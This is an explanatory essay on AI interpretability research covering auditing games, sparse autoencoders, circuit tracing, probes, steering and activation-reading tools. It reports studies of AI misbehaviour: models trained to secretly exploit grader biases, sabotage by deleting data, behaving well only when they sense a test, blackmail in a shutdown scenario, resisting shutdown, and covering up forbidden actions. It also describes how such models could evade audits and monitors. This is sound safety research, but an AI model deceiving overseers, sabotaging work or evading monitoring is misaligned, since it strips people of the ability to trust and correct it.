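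Google DeepMind's team is less strict about keeping the two apart, and describes the use of a model's internals to influence training as an "emerging, exciting area". One method suppresses unwanted concepts while a model learns a new task, to steer it away from bad solutions. The team admits that enough pressure from training breaks all such methods, and it is most optimistic about gentle nudges. A developer could perhaps use some tools for training and reserve others for the final check, but the reserved tools would have to be different enough that a model that had learned to evade the first set would not also evade them.

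### What auditors found when they knew there was a flaw

Nobody can measure a scan's miss rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them have hidden aims. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the exercise that Amodei cites as a sign of progress.

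The flaw involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. These programs have systematic biases, such as preferring answers with some irrelevant property. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers trained a model to exploit such biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

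In one auditing study, only some teams could use sparse autoencoders to look for features. According to Nanda's 80,000 Hours interview, a team with the tool won by a wide margin. Its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so they formed a separate team, which did less well. The result is encouraging for interpretability, but the New York member may simply have been a very good auditor. The study also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. Auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in that role it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

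Unlike people, AI auditors can repeat the game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator with interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%, and both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the figures may overstate its ability.

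Testing a scan on a single planted flaw gives little information about its miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a scan misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, researchers would have to test it on 59 of them with no misses. For the 99.9% standard that Nanda suggested, they would need about 3,000. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they share only 14 hidden behaviours, so they are not 56 independent tests.

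Its results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. That rate was 22% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stricter training against confessing. White-box tools raised success on the easiest group from 40% to 47%, but on average slightly lowered it on models with the stricter training. If a tool's usefulness changes this much between versions of one model, a good result on today's models is weak evidence about the next generation.

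Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than these deliberately trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a natural problem might be spread more widely. Auditors in these games also know that something is wrong. In *AuditBench*, every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator had ten guesses at it, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

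One later experiment did include innocent models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. The auditor used behavioural tests and identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. An automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

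This is a good result, but three saboteurs is a small sample. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all three. These saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model could escape such an audit by behaving well whenever it noticed one, and models that do this are the ones people most want a scan to catch.

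### Could a good track record be enough?

Kapoor argues that people can judge AI by whether it works reliably, as they judge most technologies. If he is right, developers don't need a scan that meets all five requirements. In VentureBeat he warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Kapoor also expects AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to learn from its failures.

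A track record is good evidence when a system will keep behaving as it has so far. Aspirin meets this condition because it works the same way in a clinical trial as in ordinary use. A deceptive AI model, however, might behave well precisely to build up a good record, so a safe model and a dangerous one could have identical records. A model that behaved safely on every possible input would be safe, whatever was going on inside it. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, and a deceptive model could save its bad behaviour for the others.

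How much this matters depends on how the model is used. If a model sometimes invents court cases, a law firm can learn most of what it needs to know from a record of the model's mistakes. Testers can also do better than wait for mistakes. Nanda suggests setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, editing its chain of thought so that it believes it isn't being tested, and asking many copies the same questions to look for inconsistencies. These methods make deception harder, but a sufficiently capable model might see through them.

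The possibility of deception is therefore a good reply to Kapoor's claim that interpretability isn't *necessary* for safety, at least for models that could do great harm and might be deceptive. It doesn't answer his other claim, that interpretability isn't *sufficient*, which Nanda also accepts.

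## Progress in breaking models down into features and circuits

Amodei's hope for an MRI grew out of a more ambitious programme to understand a model completely. Researchers would list every concept the model uses and then map how the concepts combine to produce its answers. The programme assumes that a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything the model does. An Alignment Forum post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, spells out this assumption and questions it. If the assumption is true, researchers can reach full coverage by making the catalogue longer, but that won't work if some of the computation doesn't consist of features.

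### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a model stores its concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to separate the concepts. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a much simpler network that they train on the model's activations.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point, such as Gemma's running list of 2,560 numbers. Call one of these lists *x*.
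2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, which may have millions of entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, and its value (zero or more) is how strongly that feature is active.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original list from *f*. Every feature has its own direction, which is a fixed list of 2,560 numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

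A list that long could reproduce *x* in countless ways, most of them as unreadable as the original. So the training program also pushes nearly all the entries of *f* to zero, on the theory that any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model knows. In the standard version, it adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

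The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. In the second term, the sparsity penalty, *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and Σᵢ adds up the strengths of all the features. Researchers choose *λ*, which sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. They also keep the decoder's directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

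The choice of *λ* affects which features come out, and nothing in the model being studied determines which value is right. Suppose an autoencoder can rebuild an activation with an error of 10 using features whose strengths add up to 40, or with an error of 8 using more features, whose strengths add up to 70. If *λ* is 0.1, the losses are 14 and 15, so training favours using fewer features. If *λ* is 0.05, the losses are 12 and 11.5, so training favours using more.

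After training, researchers read the passages on which each feature is most active and label the feature, or have another AI do so. The label is a guess at what those passages have in common.

### What the feature counts mean

Amodei estimates that Anthropic's 30 million features are at most 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that fraction doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands, because researchers choose the length of the list *f* before training starts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a related tool for Claude 3.5 Haiku in several sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million features. (The match with Sonnet's 30 million is a coincidence.) Someone with enough computing power could set the length to a billion, but that alone wouldn't make them understand the whole model.

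The quality of the features has also been disappointing. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the early excitement of 2023 faded by 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" in a tiny model might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Some common quality scores don't show whether a feature was learned by the model or is an artefact, because autoencoders also find tidy-looking features in networks whose weights are still random.

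Still, the model does use at least some of these features, since swapping "Texas" for "California" changed its answer. But such tests cover one feature at a time, and nobody has tested 30 million of them this way.

### How circuit tracing works

A list of features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In two papers published on 27 March 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to trace these connections. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it answers the Dallas question.

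Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each token. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads. Anthropic's researchers instead used a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The loss still combines an error and a sparsity penalty, now summed over all the layers.

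Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which roughly copies the original using more readable parts. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the copy's numbers differ from the original model's, and they reuse the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so the two could still reach the answer in different ways.

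The researchers can now draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of what influenced what. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection between them. If "Texas" had a strength of 5 and its connection to "say Austin" a weight of 0.4, it would contribute 2. Adding up all the arrows that arrive at a feature gives its total input, which decides whether it becomes active.

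Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. A person then groups the remaining features by meaning, which is how the Dallas graph became a diagram small enough to print.

### A rhyme and a hidden goal

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that the model had candidate endings before it wrote any of the second line. At the line break before that line, features for the sound of "it" had switched on features for "rabbit" and "habit". Models write one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues had expected this one to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

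The researchers tested whether the model plans its rhymes by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating one for "green", a planning feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model improvised or their tool failed to detect a plan.

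The same researchers traced the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The model had a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the programs that graded it, and one feature represented those biases. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same 100 questions, it was active in only one. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

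This is close to what Amodei wants from a scan, since the goal showed up inside the model even in conversations it didn't visibly affect. But the researchers already knew what goal they were looking for. They say they also had a clear guess about what they would find in another case, in which the model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to a sum while appearing to calculate it. So neither case shows how well the method would work on a model with an unknown fault.

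### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Researchers can still make discoveries with this method, but they can't use it to rule out problems in the other three quarters of prompts.

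Many of the failures involve attention. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by extending the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

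A second source of failure is "dark matter", the researchers' term for the part of the computation that the features don't reproduce. It appears in the graph as corrections shown without a cause or meaning. In one test, a user asked for a program to steal passwords but scrambled the spelling and capitals. The model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was dark matter. This gap is worrying because people who want to misuse a model have reason to send it strange text.

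The graphs also show only active features, although a feature sometimes matters because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented a fact about somebody, researchers need to know why those features were inactive, and they have to pick them out from tens of millions of other inactive features.

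Finally, each graph explains one token of one response. A model that works on a software project for a day writes a huge number of tokens, and a decision to sabotage the project could depend on many of them together.

### Google DeepMind's results and change of strategy

Like Anthropic, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took up sparse autoencoders in the hope of translating any activation into readable parts. By early 2025 the team had tried them on practical tasks and decided to put less effort into them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reviews the results.

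Probes built from sparse autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar text than ordinary probes. The team had predicted that they would, because an ordinary probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up accidental patterns in them, while a probe built from a few readable features should depend on the concept itself. Attempts to use features to make a model forget specific knowledge had similarly poor results.

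Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported the same conclusion. Before releasing the model, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a method that takes minutes, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the field's years of work on them.

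Google DeepMind's team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For example, they helped researchers find that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks collecting examples of it works better. Developers can name in advance many of the problems on Amodei's list, such as lying, which weakens the case for using an MRI to find them. An MRI would be hardest to replace for finding problems that nobody has named.

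In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. Under its new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", the team starts from a problem that matters for safety and tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its chain of thought.

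Some of the reasons were technical. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may take over its work, so researchers can underestimate what the disabled part was doing. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour the team now cared about, large models reasoning at length and using tools over many steps. Researchers could build models that are readable by design, but not cheaply enough for frontier developers to use.

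The lag also helped persuade this leading team to stop working on the approach meant to close it. The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but thinks arrival within two to five years is likely enough to particularly value work that pays off by then. Counted from December 2025, that period ends between 2027 and 2030, whereas Amodei had allowed until 2030 to 2035 for a full MRI.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain, before they had a theory, how it would change the world within ten years. The commenter argued that deep understanding comes from open-ended curiosity and that researchers who must show early results will never reach it, and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Others replied that most progress is incremental and that many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one.

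The comparison with Newton is a fair warning, but it is hard to act on because curiosity-driven research that fails also looks unpromising at first. The team does leave room for curiosity, suggesting that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then find a concrete prediction to test. Two weeks may be too short for work like Darwin's. Another commenter, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

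*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more specifically that judging interpretability on task performance pits this resource-intensive work against black-box methods that don't need the same resources. It argues that the research that survives will be whatever scores best, whether or not it produces understanding. Google DeepMind's team would answer that understanding can be the task, as it is when one group hides a goal in a model and another has to find it. That works for deliberately hidden goals, but it is less clear what task would reward slow improvement in the general understanding of a model, which is the essay's point.

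The comparison also depends on how good the black-box methods are. For the model that resisted being shut down, the chain of thought supplied the explanation. If models begin to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading the chain of thought will become less informative, and studying a model's internals will seem more worth the extra effort.

### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable after all

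Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the pessimistic view, changed his mind while two of the largest teams were lowering their ambitions. He had co-written early work on circuits in image models and then led an effort at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, he argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without untangling them first.

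He starts with the neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. When he looked at the images again, he saw that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. The description can also be checked against new images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face.

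Cammarata explains neurons that respond to several concepts by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call it an arbitrary mixture. Recursive generalization predicts that the concepts sharing a neuron are related, even if the relation isn't obvious to people, whereas superposition predicts that a network puts unrelated concepts together.

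His main evidence about modern language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counts *poles*, the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron can be pushed, and which may have different jobs. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata estimates the following:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
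| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a technical paper.

The audit means looking at what activates a neuron and searching, with help from modern AI tools, for one description that covers all of it. In a frontier model, for instance, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali fit too. He advises people who are stuck on a neuron to describe it without listing nouns.

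Some reactions were euphoric. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history, and another said the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers were calmer. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

Much of the excitement came from comparing 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret at OpenAI in 2023. thezvi points out that these figures don't measure the same thing, because the 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model, and counts neurons instead of poles. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, randomly sampled 500 of its 307,200 neurons and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about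 four percentage points either way, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% is far too big to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect a looser standard for what counts as interpreted.

Nanda objects to that generosity. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its example neurons still seem to have more than one. A clever enough reader can find a common thread in almost any list. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. The model might represent this as one concept, or the description might be stretched to fit. To find out, one can write the description first and then test how well it predicts the neuron's response to new text, as with the snail's shell. Until the technical paper reports such tests for a large random sample, the 90% figure is best read as the share of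 poles for which Cammarata found a description he considered adequate.

Even if he is right about all of them, nobody would understand 2–4% of the poles. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that is 40,000 to 80,000. A more serious problem is that someone could know what each neuron does without knowing what they do together. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

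Cammarata answers that understanding compounds. Each neuron researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. He calls the further hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". thezvi is between the two camps and considers the essay an important update about how models form, but not a sign that anyone is about to solve interpretability.

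Even on a cautious reading, the work weakens one argument for pessimism about interpretability. If neurons are mostly readable, researchers can study them directly, without a separate tool whose size and sparsity they have to choose and whose errors they have to explain. The work doesn't refute superposition, which small artificial networks demonstrably use. The dispute is over how much of it occurs in large networks.

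### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had remained the best-known home of the original programme, and in June 2026 it was still publishing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in its *Circuits Updates* (2026). But on 3 December 2026 its interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year and that complete understanding was no longer its main focus. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research into how models think at levels of abstraction other than the individual component.

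Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with the tools. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may be getting less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In that situation, black-box methods are no longer the easy alternative, and tools that read activations directly become more urgent.

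Claude and other models had also begun to attack real people's computers outside the laboratory and to try to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody had to find out why, and the answer often depended on what the model was "thinking" at the time or which part of its situation had prompted the decision. Interpretability researchers were well placed to answer such questions, but doing so left them less time to work on a complete map. The complete map had also proved difficult to make, while translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it.

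The change affects Amodei's two targets differently. Work that becomes useful in 6 to 18 months would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, and catching misaligned behaviour as it happens is close to his goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. The full MRI requires a broader understanding of models, and Anthropic now has fewer people working mainly on that.

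## Reading model activations for audits and monitoring

Researchers have built tools for answering single questions from a model's activations, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, without listing every concept the model uses. These tools leave most of the model unexplained, and some are themselves language models that nobody fully understands, but developers can already use them on the models they sell.

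### Linear probes

The cheapest of these tools is the linear probe, which takes the activations at one point in the model and returns a single score. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and a probe for deception had weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.8 and a constant of −1. For activations of 2, −1 and 3, the score is 1 − 1 + 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. For activations of 1, 0.5 and −1, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.8. If researchers set the alarm to go off above zero, only the first set of activations triggers it. A probe on Gemma's running list would need 2,560 weights, but that is still little enough arithmetic for a developer to run the probe on every token the model reads or writes.

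Researchers train the probe's weights on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then test the probe on examples they held back. A high score on this test doesn't show that the probe works in unfamiliar situations, and the labels for deception are often doubtful.

False alarms are a bigger problem in monitoring than in a one-off audit, because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of those and flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. So a probe like this makes sense as a first filter, followed by slower, more careful checks on whatever it flags.

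Features from sparse autoencoders can also serve as probes. When Anthropic's researchers find a feature in one worrying transcript, they can look for it in others. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. In June 2026 the researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before extracting features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for picking out the right turn from a group of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, so averaging seems to preserve the general meaning of a turn but lose details.

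### Steering a model that suspects a test

In steering, researchers change a model's activations while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes too. To steer against test awareness, they run the model on two matched prompts, only one of which says the model is being tested. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and they subtract some of it from the model's activations while it works on the real task.

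When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put this work first among the case studies that influenced him. Steering also puts the model into states it might never reach by itself, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. But the increase suggests that the 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

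*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a more detailed experiment on the same model. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers ran six versions of this scenario 30 times each. They then removed the directions linked to 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and ran everything again.

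The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180, or about 7%, too large a difference to attribute to chance. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. So suspicion of a test explains only some of its good behaviour.

Some of the 13 attempts could be due to worse reasoning, which weakens the result. The 28 fragments include "fals" and "hypoth", and a model that has trouble representing falsehoods or hypotheticals may reason worse.

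Test awareness may also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to "metagame", or reason about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company was somewhat surprised, and thinks the gap depends partly on what the model believes the test is for.

### Asking questions about activations

To build a probe or a steering direction, researchers have to name a concept and collect examples of it. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and any plain-English question as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several from copies of the models they wanted to study.

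The researchers run the target model on a prompt and record its activations. They then write a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive, and put placeholder tokens before it. They scale the recorded activations to match the size of the oracle's own activations at those placeholders, then add them there. The oracle then writes an answer.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. Researchers can generate examples of this third kind from any text without labelling it. Training took ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

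Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. When the secret was a coded instruction that the model followed silently, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a black-box method still did better, in which researchers got the model to complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

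The improvement from 4% to 21% is large, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. It was not trained to express uncertainty and often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret word has no obvious way to tell which answers are correct.

There is also some doubt about what the oracles are reading. Activations carry traces of the text a model has just processed, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this as a serious obstacle to evaluating them. To get around it, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle for a detail such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies,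 and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The text did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have read at least some of them from the activations.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers present the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the last one, and measure how strongly it leans towards each answer rather than just recording its choice.

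### Translating activations into text and back

An oracle can only answer the questions somebody thinks to ask. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers presented a tool that describes activations without being asked a question, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs of text. The second reconstructs the activation from that text alone, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards both copies for making the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

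Nobody has to supply a correct description, because the original activation serves as the answer key. The researchers report the quality of the copy as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the tool) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the tool gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

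The tool helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translations showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Someone using an oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

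Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for test awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't mention. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and an AI grader marked the response as "aware" if any translation referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives some of the results, and their paper adds the figure for coding sessions.

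| What the model was doing | Responses with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Solving problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Taking a safety test about destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Working in Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Answering real users on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the safety test, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Both coding sessions turned out to be conversations about designing tests.

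The low flag rates in real use are more reassuring than the grader's 97% agreement with human markers. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of translations at random, about 78% of responses with 50 translations would contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Since it flagged so few real conversations, its false-alarm rate there must be well below 3%.

Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so the researchers tried to change the belief and see whether the measurement changed too. They steered the model towards and away from test awareness, and the measurement moved in the expected direction in all six tests they tried. They also rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. On eleven tests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though some of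 the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These checks support using the tool for comparisons, but they don't establish 26% as the true rate, because the rule that one flagged token out of 50 is enough is arbitrary. In the blackmail scenario, the tool found less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the short passage where it appeared.

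The same researchers returned to the auditing game, using the model that secretly exploits biases in its graders. Their AI auditor had no access to the training data, which earlier auditors had relied on. It found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it. However, the tool had to read the right layer. Versions trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the graders, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

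### How much of the text is invented?

Fluent translations of a model's activations are easy to believe, but some of what they contain is false. One translation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers could catch these errors by checking the original text, but they can't check a statement about what the model was planning that way.

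Claims in the translations were more often true when they described themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the translations for repeated themes and confirm important findings in other ways. They established these patterns only for claims about the text, so applying them to claims about a model's reasoning requires an extra assumption. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

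Another reason for caution is how training starts. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The tool therefore began by imitating one model's guesses about another's internal state. Later training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, but the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

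The best evidence that the text isn't just plausible fiction comes from editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd answers more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation, not just its choice of words. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

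Activation oracles also make things up, and leading questions can make this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a response about electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

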